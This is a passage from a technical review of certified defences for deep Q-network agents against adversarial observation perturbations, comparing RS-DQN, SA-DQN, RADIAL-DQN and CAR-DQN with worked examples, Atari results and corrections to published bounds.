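| Road Runner | 9,406.67 | 5,166.67 | 1.23 |
| Pong | 20.20 | 5.13 | 1.08 |

The drop in score from plain DQN to RS-DQN ranges from almost nothing in Freeway to most of the winning margin in Pong. Fischer and colleagues call RS-DQN's scores similar but slightly lower, which is accurate only for Freeway and Boxing. The comparison slightly favours the plain DQN, because they tested its best snapshot from training but RS-DQN's final weights.

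They also read a radius above 1 as proof that the action survives any change of one level. That is true for a single step, but the reported radii are averages. If half the steps in Pong had a radius of 0.5 and half had 1.65, the average would be the reported 1.075, but only half the steps would be certified at one level. The action certification rate, which Zhang and colleagues introduced the next year, avoids this problem by counting the steps that are certified.

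RS-DQN also has a version without proofs, which trains the student on attacked observations. Under a four-step attack in Pong, this version scored 15.87, while the DQN scored −20.73. The RS-DQN scores in the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by Oikarinen and colleagues come from this version, so those comparisons don't cover the certified one.

### SA-DQN: a penalty on the largest possible gap

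Zhang and colleagues train a single network. They start from a theorem that bounds how much an attacker can reduce a policy's expected return. This reduction is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted observation can cause. For a DQN, that change is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it doesn't.

The constant in the theorem is 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, it is 19,802, while two returns can differ by at most 200. For a DQN, the theorem is therefore informative only if no perturbed observation changes the action in any state. It supports training the network to keep its actions fixed, but it doesn't estimate how much return is lost when a few of them change.

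The penalty works on the gap between the best action and its rivals. Let a* be the action with the largest value at the true state s. For each state in the training batch, the penalty is

max( largest value of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) over all ŝ in B(s) and all a ≠ a*, −c ).

If the first term is negative, a* has the highest value everywhere in the ball; if it is positive, some observation there may give another action a higher value. Once a* leads by at least c everywhere in the ball, this hinge penalty stays at −c and no longer affects the weights. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus κ times the penalty, with κ between 0.005 and 0.02.

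Finding the exact maximum is too slow, so SA-DQN uses an upper bound u, computed from a mixture of interval and linear bounds. It bounds the difference Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) directly instead of bounding each value separately and subtracting. The agent trains for 1.5 million steps without the penalty, then for another 4 million as ε gradually increases to one brightness level.

The certificate uses the same bound, u. If u ≤ 0 for every other action, no observation in the ball can make the agent prefer one of them. In the tests, Zhang and colleagues centred the ball on the true state, so the certificate covers every observation an attacker could supply. A deployed agent would centre the ball on its observation, and the certificate would then mean that the agent would have chosen the same action had it seen the true state.

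A fixed margin can distort correct values when two actions are nearly equal in value. Zhang and colleagues describe the margin c as a small constant, but Oikarinen and colleagues report that SA-DQN required a gap of 1. In the small network, a1 is worth 2 and a2 is worth 1.2, so the gap is only 0.8 without an attack. To reach a gap of 1, training has to raise a1's value or lower a2's, even if both were correct.

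Oikarinen and colleagues looked for this bias by comparing each prediction with the discounted reward the agent then collected. SA-DQN's predictions were consistently too high over one episode of Freeway. One episode is weak evidence, but we would expect this bias from the loss. An action certificate remains valid despite the bias because it depends only on which output is largest, but the bias would undermine CARRL's certificate, which treats the outputs as amounts of reward.

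### RADIAL-DQN: a penalty on overlap, weighted by value

Confusing two equally good actions costs nothing, so RADIAL-DQN mostly ignores such cases. For the action taken, a, and each other action y, Oikarinen and colleagues define

Q_diff = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y))

overlap = max(0, Q_up(y) − Q_low(a) + 0.5 Q_diff)

penalty = the sum of Q_diff × overlap over all y.

Q_up and Q_low are interval bounds over the ball. Without the last term, the overlap would be the stretch of values that the two ranges share. The 0.5 Q_diff term adds a margin, so the penalty is zero only when the gap between the ranges is at least half the gap between the values themselves. The program treats Q_diff as a constant when it computes gradients, because otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by making all its values equal. The full loss is 0.8 times the ordinary loss plus 0.2 times the penalty.

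In the small network, the observed value of a1 is 2, and interval bounds give it a range of 1 to 4. We assume a2 is worth 1.2 in every state.

1. Q_diff is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the margin is 0.4.
2. The overlap is 1.2 − 1 + 0.4 = 0.6.
3. The penalty is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

If training raises a1's lower bound from 1 to 1.6 without changing the values, the penalty falls to zero. The table repeats the calculation for other values of a2 and adds SA-DQN's penalty with c = 1, using the same bounds.

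| Value of a2 | Q_diff | Overlap with margin | RADIAL penalty | SA-DQN penalty | a1 certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.9 | no |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.2 | no |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.5 | yes |

SA-DQN's penalty is largest for the near-tie at 1.9, where a mistake would lose 0.1 in action value at the observation, while RADIAL's is smallest there. RADIAL's penalty should distort the values less, but it also does little to make actions certifiable at steps where the choice hardly matters. A lower certification rate for RADIAL-DQN therefore does not always mean a worse agent.

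RADIAL-DQN also certifies that the action cannot change, which holds when Q_low(a) is above Q_up(y) for every other action y. It uses the dueling design and bounds only the advantages, holding V at its value for the unperturbed state. This is valid for comparing actions, because V cancels. However, Q_low(a) is then not a true lower bound on the action's value, because V could be lower elsewhere in the ball, so it should not be used in CARRL's certificate.

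The score in RoadRunner depended heavily on the margin. Oikarinen and colleagues had chosen the factor 0.5 for simplicity, and it gave a score of 44,495 without an attack, while 0.25 gave 20,385 and 0.75 gave 4,870. With 0.75 the score was also exactly 4,870 under every attack, and they suspect that the agent had collapsed to some simple policy.

An earlier form of their loss shows the same danger in Freeway. It penalised the largest error that the ordinary loss could reach within the ball, and the resulting agent had a certification rate of 100% but scored only 21.75 at every attack strength. An agent trained with the overlap penalty scored 33.2. A certification rate is of little use without the score, because an agent that ignores its input is perfectly certifiable.

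### Training time

Training with bounds takes longer. On a single graphics card, Zhang and colleagues needed about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN and 50 for SA-DQN. Oikarinen and colleagues measured 35 hours for SA-DQN on their own hardware and 17 for RADIAL-DQN, including the ordinary training that comes first. Li and colleagues later trained both from the same starting network for 4.5 million frames, which took 27 hours for SA-DQN and 12 for RADIAL-DQN. In both comparisons, SA-DQN took about twice as long as RADIAL-DQN.

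Most of the difference probably comes from the bounds. RADIAL-DQN uses plain intervals, while Zhang and colleagues chose a tighter but slower method for SA-DQN because they expected intervals to make training unstable. Results from Oikarinen and colleagues support this concern. With plain intervals, SA-DQN still won at Pong but scored 0 in BankHeist. Tighter bounds did not improve RADIAL-DQN's normal scores, which stayed about the same in three games and fell from 44,495 to 35,240 in RoadRunner.

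The published scores of RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN are harder to compare than their training times because the two networks trained for different numbers of steps. RADIAL-DQN started from Zhang and colleagues' released DQN, which had already trained for 6 million steps, and added 4.5 million more. SA-DQN trained for 6 million steps in total.

### The name "certified defense"

Researchers who train image classifiers with bounds often call the result a "certified defense". Oikarinen and colleagues reject the name in a footnote because such training cannot provide certificates on unseen data. A low training loss means that the bounds were tight, on average, at the states in the training data. Certifying the action at a new state requires a separate calculation at that state, which may fail.

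The best result from Zhang and colleagues has the same limit. They certified every step of their Pong test episodes, but each episode starts from a random position. They could not check every possible start, so the certification rate applies only to the episodes they ran.

The objection is to the name and to guarantees given in advance. An agent can still compute bounds at each new observation, as CARRL does, to determine which of its decisions are certified. It still has to act when a decision is not certified, and none of the three training methods includes a rule for that case, but CARRL's rule would fit. At steps where one action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, adding the rule would change nothing, because CARRL also picks that action.

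### The largest error instead of the average error

All three systems treat robustness and reward as a trade-off. Li and colleagues (2024) dispute that the trade-off is necessary. They assume that the optimal action at each state is also optimal at every other state in the ball around it. Their proof is more involved, but the idea is that an attacker then cannot show the agent a state that calls for a different action, so a policy that acts optimally on what it sees also acts optimally under attack.

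The assumption fails in Zhang and colleagues' three-state environment, where the attacker can show any state in place of any other. Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare in complex tasks and estimate their volume at around ε^d, where d is the number of inputs. This estimate is right if the states where two actions tie are isolated points. If the best action switches along a surface, every state within ε of the surface is an exception, and the volume shrinks only in proportion to ε. An agent can also visit exceptions often even if their volume is small. In cartpole, the best push switches from left to right near the upright position, where a good agent spends its time.

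Their account of why ordinary DQNs are fragile holds even if the exceptions are rare. The ordinary loss reduces the average error, which can be small even when the error is large in a few narrow regions. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 and one action is always better by 1. A network might rank the actions wrongly in 100 evenly spaced regions, each 0.0001 wide. It would choose correctly at 99% of states, yet an attacker who can shift the state by up to ε = 0.005 could reach one of these regions from anywhere. If the largest error were below 0.5, half the gap between the actions, the network would rank them correctly at every state.

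Li and colleagues prove a general version of this and call the largest error in the DQN's update equation the Bellman infinity-error. Nobody can compute it exactly, so their system, CAR-DQN, minimises a substitute. For each stored step with target y, the loss is

the largest |y − Q(ŝ, a)| over all ŝ in B(s),

and steps with larger losses get more weight. With intervals, the largest error is at one end of the range. In the small network, if the target is 2 and a1's range is 1 to 4, the loss is 2, although the estimate at the observation is exactly right.

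CAR-DQN's certification rates were between 94.7% and 98.5% on the four games, and its RoadRunner score was 49,500. Training on the average error, without a ball, certified no steps. Li and colleagues take this as support for their theory. A simpler explanation is that the bound over the ball, which the earlier systems also had, seems to account for nearly all of the certification. Certification rates were still between 94.0% and 98.0% when Li and colleagues gave every step equal weight and kept the worst case over the ball. The extra weight on large errors did improve the RoadRunner score, which was 40,890 without it.

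CAR-DQN's loss also closely resembles the one Oikarinen and colleagues used to score 21.75 in Freeway, but it does not square the errors or add terms for the actions not taken. CAR-DQN scored 33.3 in the same game, so small changes to a loss of this kind can greatly affect how well the agent learns to play.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption about states with a restriction on the attacker, who may show only observations with the same optimal action as the true state. It also extends the method to policies with continuous actions. The restriction makes the theorem tidier, but a real attacker has no reason to obey it, and the obvious states to attack are those near where the optimal action changes.

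A design by Nie and colleagues (2024) builds the network so that its outputs can change only at a limited rate. If no output can change by more than L times the largest change in any input, an action that leads by g is certified for every ε below g/(2L), without bound propagation. With L = 1, a lead of 0.008 is enough to certify an action against changes of one brightness level. Such a network can't react sharply to a small detail, even when the right action depends on it.

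*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains action-value networks to have larger certified radii under smoothing. Its certificates concern the expected return when observations contain Gaussian noise, and each certification run uses 10,000 noisy games. Like RS-DQN, it has one policy imitate another, which made training more stable.

The recent paper *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* keeps the pessimism but drops the bounds from the loss. In the deep version of its method, training starts from an ordinary DQN, and the agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case value over a box of possible states. The learning target is the ordinary one, computed at the true next state, and in cartpole only the last layer changes. At test time the agent takes the action with the highest value at the observation. Nothing in this loss keeps output bounds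 tight, so there is no reason to expect the network to be easier to certify than an ordinary DQN.

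## A two-step example: how a certified action can lead to a state where attacks succeed

A per-step certificate covers a single decision, but an agent earns its return over a whole episode. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) object that the bounds in CARRL, RS-DQN and RADIAL-DQN do not account for how attacks change the states an agent visits. An action that seems safe now can therefore lead to a state where later attacks do great damage. SA-DQN, which they do not list, has the same kind of certificate.

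In the paper's example, an agent can walk home by two routes. Both avoid the rocks when nobody interferes, but one passes close to a bomb while the other stays well clear of it. A defence may guarantee that an attack changes the agent's actions only slightly, but on the route near the bomb, a slight change is enough to hit it.

An attacker can exploit this by altering an early action to send the agent to states it would otherwise never visit, or by waiting until the agent reaches a state where it is easy to mislead. In the example below, the attacker cannot alter the first action, and a variation adds an attacker who can.

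### A certified choice that loses 18

At the start, the agent chooses between two actions. Action B always earns a reward of 8 and ends the episode. Action A earns no immediate reward and takes the agent to position 0 or position 1 with equal probability, where it chooses move 0 or move 1. Move 0 earns 10 at position 0 and −10 at position 1, and move 1 does the reverse. Rewards are not discounted.

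An agent that reads its position correctly always earns 10 after A, so A is worth 10. B is worth 8. Suppose the bounds at the start are 9.5 to 10.5 for A and 7.5 to 8.5 for B. A's lower bound is above B's upper bound, so no observation in the ball can change the agent's choice.

None of the defences has any reason to object to A:

- CARRL compares 9.5 with 7.5 and takes A.
- RADIAL-DQN's overlap is 8.5 − 9.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so its penalty is zero.
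- SA-DQN with a margin of 1 is also satisfied, because A leads by at least 1 everywhere in the ball.

Tighter bounds would not help, since the exact values favour A too.

At the second step ε is 0.6, and the policy takes move 0 for observations below 0.5 and move 1 for those above. The attacker shows 0.55 when the true position is 0 and 0.45 when it is 1. Both changes are within the limit, and the agent makes the wrong move every time. It earns −10, which is 18 less than B would have earned.

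The attack succeeds partly because of the policy at the second step. An observation between 0.4 and 0.6 could come from either position, so a better policy picks a move at random in that range and makes the obvious move elsewhere. This policy still earns 10 without an attack and averages 0 under attack.

No policy can do better than 0 under attack, because the attacker can show 0.5 at both positions. If the agent then takes move 0 with probability p, it earns 20p − 10 on average at position 0 and 10 − 20p at position 1, and these average to 0 for every p. Remembering the first observation doesn't help, because the agent made it before chance picked the position.

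CARRL's rule also gets 0 at the second step. If the network's values switch sharply at 0.5, the ball around any observation between −0.1 and 1.1 contains states on both sides of the switch. The lowest value of each move is then −10, so the moves tie. An agent that always breaks the tie the same way is right half the time, with or without an attack.

| First action | Rule at the second step | Return without an attack | Value under attack |
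|---|---|---|---|
| A | Switch moves at 0.5 | 10 | −10 |
| A | Pick at random between 0.4 and 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| A | CARRL, ties always broken the same way | 0 | 0 |
| B | None needed | 8 | 8 |

CARRL's certificate does reflect the risk at the second step, where it allows for a loss of 10 − (−10) = 20, but by then the agent has already given up the guaranteed 8.

### What an action value leaves out

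Before Liang and colleagues raised this objection, Everett and colleagues had partly answered it. They point out that an image classifier's mistake has immediate consequences but doesn't affect later inputs, while an agent's action changes what it will face next. CARRL compares actions by their action values because these already account for future rewards. They call this a first step towards handling such feedback in certification.

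Action values do account for ordinary consequences. If A led to a position where even a well-informed agent earned only 5, A's value would be 5 and CARRL would choose B. In the example, A's value of 10 is what an agent earns if it reads its position correctly at the second step. Bounding that value over all possible first observations does not account for an attack at the second step.

Training doesn't lower the value of A at the start to account for later attacks either. The ordinary DQN target for A uses the largest action value at the true next position, which is 10. RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN add a penalty at the two positions, where the network is easy to mislead. The network cannot remove that penalty and keep accurate values, because an observation of 0.5 belongs to both balls. But the penalty doesn't lower the value of A at the start.

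### The state-adversarial decision process

The agent needs the value under attack, which Zhang and colleagues define using the state-adversarial Markov decision process. This model adds a permitted set B(s) for every state s to an ordinary Markov decision process. An attacker chooses the agent's observation from B(s) to do the most harm, whereas fixed probabilities determine the observation in the more familiar partially observable model.

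Once the policy π and the attacker's function ν are both fixed, the two merge into a single policy that takes action π(ν(s)) in state s, and all the standard results apply. The harder case fixes only π and lets the attacker choose the best ν. Zhang and colleagues prove that the value under attack then satisfies

V(s) = the minimum, over all ŝ in B(s), of the expected value of R + γV(s′),

where the agent draws its action from π(ŝ) but the reward R and the next state s′ follow from the true state s. V appears on both sides, so the equation covers attacks on the current observation and on every later one. Liang and colleagues base their training method on a closely related equation.

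In the two-step example, the minimum at either position is −10. At the start, the agent takes A under every permitted observation, so the value there is also −10. If the agent had been built to take B, the starting value would be 8.

The proof treats the attacker as a reinforcement learning agent whose environment includes the victim. The attacker's actions are the observations it shows the victim, and its rewards are the negatives of the victim's. By standard reinforcement learning theory, a best attacker therefore exists, and it needs neither randomness nor memory.

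A program can compute V by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ, so with γ = 0.99, reducing an error of 100 to 1 takes about 460 passes. This is easy for a table of three states. But the program needs the transition probabilities and must go through every state and every permitted observation, which is infeasible for Atari images.

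Finding the best policy against such an attacker is harder, even in a small environment. Zhang and colleagues show this with their three-state environment, where the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns nothing under attack. With γ = 0.99, choosing actions at random earns 50 from every state. Always taking action 1 earns 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third.

Two theorems follow from these numbers. First, for some policies that use randomness, no deterministic policy does as well from every state, which never happens in an ordinary decision process. Second, there may be no policy that is best from every state. To beat "always action 1", a policy would have to keep the two values of 100 and sometimes take action 2 in the third state. The attacker could then show the third state in place of the other two and lower their values.

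Despite the second theorem, a finite environment has a best policy for any one starting state. In the two-step example, that policy takes B.

### Adding up the gaps

The performance difference lemma gives an exact connection between per-step certificates and the return. It expresses the difference between two policies' returns as a sum over steps, and is usually credited to Kakade and Langford (2002), *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*.

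Let Q* be the exact optimal action values, and V*(s) the largest of them in state s. While under attack, the agent is in state s_t at step t and takes action a_t. Call V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) the gap at that step. It is the action value the agent gives up there, and it is never negative. The derivation for an undiscounted episode has three steps:

1. By the definition of an action value, Q*(s_t, a_t) is the expected value of r_t + V*(s_{t+1}), the reward now plus the best value available afterwards.
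2. The expected gap is therefore the expected value of V*(s_t) − r_t − V*(s_{t+1}).
3. When the gaps are added up, the V* subtracted at each step cancels the V* added at the next. What remains is V*(s_0) minus the sum of the rewards, because nothing is left to earn after the last step.

The result is

V*(s_0) − expected return under attack = expected sum of the gaps.

Discounting multiplies the gap at step t by γ^t. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses the same cancellation to prove the general lemma.

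In the two-step example, the gaps are 0 at the first step and 20 at the second. Their sum is the difference between the 10 the agent could have earned and the −10 it gets, so the whole loss comes from the second step. The first certificate was correct, since taking A loses nothing if the agent reads its position correctly afterwards.

So action values that ignore later attacks are enough to calculate the total loss from an attack, provided we sum the gaps at the states the agent visits under attack. Summing over other states can give the wrong total, as a variation of the example shows. In this variation, the start state has a third action, D, which earns a certain reward of 10.1 and ends the episode, and the attacker can make the agent take any of the three actions.

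An attacker can cause a loss of 20.1 by making the agent take A, for a gap of 0.1, and then misleading it at the next position, for a gap of 20. Adding up the worst gaps over attack-free episodes would put the maximum loss at only 2.1. Without an attack, the agent takes D and never reaches position 0 or 1, so the sum includes only the start, where the largest gap is 10.1 − 8 = 2.1, from taking B. A near-tie at the start is enough to cause this shift in visited states, which Liang and colleagues describe.

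In this variation, the attacker also benefits from planning ahead. The simulated attacker in the experiments by Everett and colleagues would aim for B, the action with the lowest value, and leave the agent with 8. An attacker who looks one step further aims for A, although its value is almost the highest, and leaves the agent with −10. Everett and colleagues list protection against an attacker who can plan several steps ahead as an open question.

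CARRL's certificate is an upper bound on the gap at each step, so the sum of the certificates bounds the expected loss. The agent computes each certificate from the observation it receives and can therefore keep a running total during a real attack, but that total is complete only when the episode ends. A guarantee in advance requires a bound that holds in every state an attacker could bring about, and test episodes with one simulated attack provide only the total for that attack.

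Even a limit on the gap that holds in every state can give a weak bound on the total loss. If no gap exceeds c, the loss is at most c/(1 − γ), or 100c when γ = 0.99. In the pedestrian task, where an episode earns between −0.25 and 1, certificates of 0.05 on each of 25 steps would add up to 1.25 without discounting, which is the largest loss possible.

Each certificate also allows 2α for errors in the network, and these allowances add up in the same way, to 2α/(1 − γ). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this adds 20 to the limit on the loss.

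### Checking the bound on lost value

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues that motivates SA-DQN's penalty limits the loss without using action values. If δ is the largest total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities) that a permitted observation can cause, the loss is at most

2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × max|R| × δ,

where max|R| is the largest absolute reward.

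This constant is slightly too small. The proof starts from a theorem by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which limits the difference between two policies' returns by the sum of two terms. One covers the change in immediate rewards, and the other covers the change in visited states. Achiam and colleagues divide the term for immediate rewards by 1 − γ, because they scale the discounted frequencies of the visited states so that they sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues use the same scaling but omit the division. Restoring it gives

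2/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)² = 2/(1 − γ)²

as the factor in front of max|R| × δ.

The performance difference lemma also gives the same constant. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states it in a form that multiplies each change in an action's probability by that action's value. Two action values can differ by at most 2 max|R|/(1 − γ), so a change of δ in probability at one step lowers the expected return from that step by at most δ times that amount. Summing over the discounted steps multiplies this bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

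The published bound fails in a small example. Let γ = 0.5. In the working state, the careful action earns 1 and leaves the machine working, while the careless action earns −1 and breaks it permanently. In the broken state, every action earns −1. The policy always takes the careful action in the working state, but it takes the careless action 1% of the time in the broken state, where the choice makes no difference. The attacker can show the policy the broken state when the machine is working.

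Without an attack the working state is worth 2. Under attack its value v satisfies

v = 0.99(1 + 0.5v) + 0.01 × (−2),

which gives v = 1.921 and a loss of 0.079. The published constant is 6 and allows a loss of only 0.06. The corrected constant is 8 and allows 0.08.

The correction hardly matters at the discount factor used in the Atari experiments, γ = 0.99. With rewards between −1 and 1, it raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000. The proportional increase is largest at γ = 0.5, where the corrected constant is a third larger than the published one.

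The correction doesn't fix the theorem's bigger weakness, which is that its bound is too loose. If an attacker can change even one action of a deterministic policy such as a DQN's, δ is 1 and the corrected bound is 1/(1 − γ) times the largest possible loss, or 100 times in the Atari experiments, where γ = 0.99. The bound is little better for a policy that uses randomness, because with the same γ it falls below the largest possible loss only if δ is under 1%.

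The theorem also uses the largest change over all states, even if the agent rarely visits the state where it occurs and the change loses little value. A changed action in one rarely visited state, where two actions have nearly equal values, is enough to make δ equal to 1. The sum of the gaps is more informative because it weights each changed action by the value lost, but it requires accurate action values and the right set of states.

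### When every step is certified

The objection fails if the agent's action is certified in every state it can reach without an attack. The attack cannot change the first action, so the next state is the same as it would have been without the attack. The action there is certified too, and so on to the end of the episode, so the actions, the visited states and the return all stay the same. In the two-step example, this would happen with ε = 0.4, because the attacker could not move an observation past 0.5, and the agent would earn its 10.

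Zhang and colleagues make the same point about SA-DQN's fully certified Pong episodes. No attack within the limit could change the scores in those episodes, given the same starting conditions and random events. The argument also applies to Freeway, where the action certification rate was also 100%, although SA-DQN scored 30 there and an ordinary DQN scored 34.

Even when the certified rate is only slightly below 100%, a fully certified episode can be unlikely. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of being certified, independently of the others. The chance that all 500 steps of an episode are certified is then 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. At SA-DQN's rate of 98.4% in BankHeist, it would be about 0.03%. An even chance of a fully certified episode would require a rate of about 99.86%.

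Real steps are not independent, since consecutive frames of a game look alike and difficult moments last for a while. If the uncertified steps came in runs of 50, a 99% rate would mean about one run every ten episodes, and roughly 90% of episodes would be fully certified. The share of fully certified episodes is more useful than the average rate to anyone who cares about the return, because it shows whether uncertified steps are clustered in a few episodes or scattered across many.

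In an episode that is not fully certified, the guarantee covers the rewards up to the first uncertified step. After that, an attacker may have sent the agent to a state off the attack-free path, where the certificates computed along that path don't apply. To find the worst return, a program would have to try every action the attacker could cause at each uncertified step and follow each resulting path.

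Zhang and colleagues give the number of runs as n^m for n uncertified states with m possible actions each. It should be m^n, which is far larger. Ten uncertified steps with two possible actions each give 1,024 sequences of actions, whereas their formula gives 100. Each sequence can also lead to further uncertified steps.

In RoadRunner, only 47.5% of SA-DQN's steps were certified. If each uncertified step allowed two possible actions, a 500-step episode would have roughly 10^79 action sequences to check. Yet the agent averaged 44,732 points under a ten-step gradient attack and 44,638 without one. The missing certificates may reflect loose bounds, or steps where the choice of action hardly affects the score. But the attack also searched only for observations that would change the current action, and did not plan which states to steer the agent toward.

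## RADIAL's worst-case test and WocaR: estimating reward under attack at every step

The action certification rate is the share of steps in test episodes at which a proof shows that no attack can change the chosen action. A rate of 100% protects the whole return, but a lower rate doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do at the remaining steps. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a high rate need not mean a high reward, because changing just one early action can send the agent down an entirely different path. Reward under attack can also be high when the rate is low, as with a version of SA-DQN that Zhang and colleagues trained with a gradient attack instead of bounds. It kept the full 21 points in Pong under attack, although none of its steps could be certified.

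Oikarinen and colleagues therefore proposed a test that measures reward under attack directly, and Liang and colleagues built WocaR, a training method that estimates this reward while the agent learns.

### Searching for the worst return

Finding the most harmful observation is hard even for a single decision, so Oikarinen and colleagues search over actions instead. At each state, they use bounds on the network's outputs to find which actions an attacker might be able to cause. They count an action as possible unless its upper bound is below another action's lower bound. In that case, the other action has a higher value everywhere in the perturbation ball, so no observation in the ball can make the agent choose the first.

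The absolute worst-case reward is the lowest total reward over all sequences of possible actions. A program finds it by playing one sequence to the end, returning to the last state with an untried possible action, trying that action, and repeating until none are left. The possible actions include every action an attacker can cause, so the result is never above the true worst case if the agent and the environment are deterministic. Otherwise, one run of a sequence shows only one of its outcomes.

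The absolute test gives a "certified reward" for a deterministic game that a program can rewind, although Zhang and colleagues had written that such a reward is impossible for most tasks because environments are too complex. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of uncertified steps, and Oikarinen and colleagues ran the test only on the first 80 steps of Freeway.

Their practical alternative is the greedy worst-case reward, which follows a single path:

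1. At the current state, compute every action's value and its bounds over the ball.
2. Keep the possible actions.
3. Take the one with the lowest action value, collect the reward and move to the next state.
4. Repeat until the episode ends, and add up the rewards.

The computation grows only linearly with episode length, but the result is not a guarantee and can be too high or too low.

The greedy test's estimate can be too low because the bounds are loose. In the small network, with a true state of 1 and ε = 0.5, interval bounds put a1's value between 1 and 4, while a2's value is exactly 1.2. Both actions count as possible, so the greedy test takes a2. No attack within the ball could make the network choose a2, because a1 has the higher value at every point in it. Linear bounds raise a1's lower bound to 1.5, which is above 1.2 and so rules a2 out.

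The greedy test's estimate can be too high because an action's ordinary value ignores later attacks. In the variation of the two-step example with three possible first actions, the attacker can cause any of them, and their ordinary values are 10 (A), 8 (B) and 10.1 (D). The greedy test uses the lowest value, B's, and returns 8. The absolute test also covers A followed by the wrong move, and returns −10.

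Oikarinen and colleagues used both tests to check whether RADIAL-DQN was sure to reach its first reward in Freeway within those 80 steps, running 20 episodes at each radius. The tests agreed on every episode at radii of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 brightness levels. At 1.3 and 1.4, they agreed on 37 of 40 episodes. In the other three, the greedy test counted a reward that some possible sequence of actions would have missed.

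This is weaker support than it looks. At a radius of one level, 99.8% of RADIAL-DQN's steps in Freeway were certified. If uncertified steps occurred independently, about 85% of 80-step episodes would contain none, and in those episodes both tests follow the same path and must agree. The comparison also covers only one agent, one game and a yes-or-no outcome. It doesn't show how much the tests would differ on an agent with many uncertified steps, where the choice between them matters.

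### Certified steps and reward on Atari

Oikarinen and colleagues then ran the greedy test on full episodes of four games. The table gives averages over 20 runs at a radius of one brightness level, or 1/255, the same radius used to train both agents. The ten-step gradient attack is designed only to change the current action.

| Game | Agent | Steps certified | No attack | Gradient attack | Greedy test |
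|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 100% | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 89.4% | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 99.8% | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.25 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 97.6% | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,196.5 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 98.1% | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 60.2% | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 99.4% | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 |

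In Pong, RADIAL-DQN kept all 21 points in the greedy test, even though the test could interfere at about one step in ten. This is probably because many of those steps hardly matter, since the paddle's position makes little difference while the ball is far away. RADIAL's loss is designed not to penalize such near-ties between actions. An actor-critic agent trained with the same kind of penalty also kept all 21 points, though only 75.5% of its steps were certified.

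SA-DQN's result in RoadRunner is much harder to interpret. The best possible attack does at least as much damage as any particular attack, so the agent's value under it is at most about 44,300. The greedy score of 0 might reflect a real attack that nobody has found, or it might come from loose bounds, which would let the test choose harmful actions that no observation can cause. About 40% of steps were uncertified, so the test had many chances to choose such actions.

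Results for an ordinary actor-critic agent suggest that loose bounds can largely determine the greedy score. Without robust training, this agent still scored 21 in Pong under gradient attacks of one and three levels, yet the greedy test gave it −21, the lowest possible score. A high greedy score is therefore more informative than a low one, which may reflect the bounds more than the agent.

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the greedy test predicts robustness better than the certification rate. They cite Freeway and Pong, where SA-DQN had the higher certification rate but, they say, RADIAL-DQN earned higher rewards. In Freeway, however, RADIAL-DQN leads by three points with or without an attack, so its advantage there comes from playing the game better. In Pong, the two agents tie at a radius of one level, both under the gradient attack and in the greedy test. RADIAL-DQN pulls ahead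 only at a radius of five levels, where it scores 21 and SA-DQN scores −19.75. Neither the greedy test nor the certification rate in the table was computed at that radius.

RoadRunner is better evidence for their conclusion that the certification rate alone is not enough. Later tests by Li and colleagues (2025) support it: CAR-DQN had only 76.0% of its steps certified, compared with 99.4% for RADIAL-DQN, but scored higher under a gradient attack of one level (49,456 against 45,990). Small differences in the rate between papers mean little, because it depends on the bounding method and on the states the agent visits. For SA-DQN in RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues reported 47.5%, Oikarinen and colleagues 60.2%, and Li and colleagues 81.9%.

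### The worst-attack Bellman operator

The greedy test overestimated the worst case in the two-step variation because it ranked actions by their ordinary values. Liang and colleagues replace these with worst-attack action values. The worst-attack value of action a in state s is the expected return from taking a and then following the policy while an attacker chooses every later observation to minimize that return.

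Their method starts from the set of actions an attacker can induce in a state:

A_adv(s) = all actions the policy takes for at least one observation in B(s).

They then define the worst-attack Bellman operator, which turns any table of action values Q into a new one:

new Q(s, a) = the expected value of R(s, a) + γ × the smallest Q(s′, a′) over all a′ in A_adv(s′).

The ordinary DQN target has the same form but uses the largest value over all actions, on the assumption that the agent will choose well in the next state. The operator is instead based on an attacker choosing from the actions it can make the policy take.

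Applying the operator repeatedly leads to the worst-attack action values from any starting point, because each pass multiplies the largest error by γ. The same is true of Zhang and colleagues' equation for the value under attack.

For a deterministic policy, the two methods agree. The earlier equation takes a minimum over observations, but an observation can do harm only through the action it causes, so a minimum over the actions the attacker can cause is enough. This makes the search much smaller, since an Atari observation has 7,056 pixels and the games have at most 18 actions. The action-value form can also be learned from stored steps and needs no table of transition probabilities.

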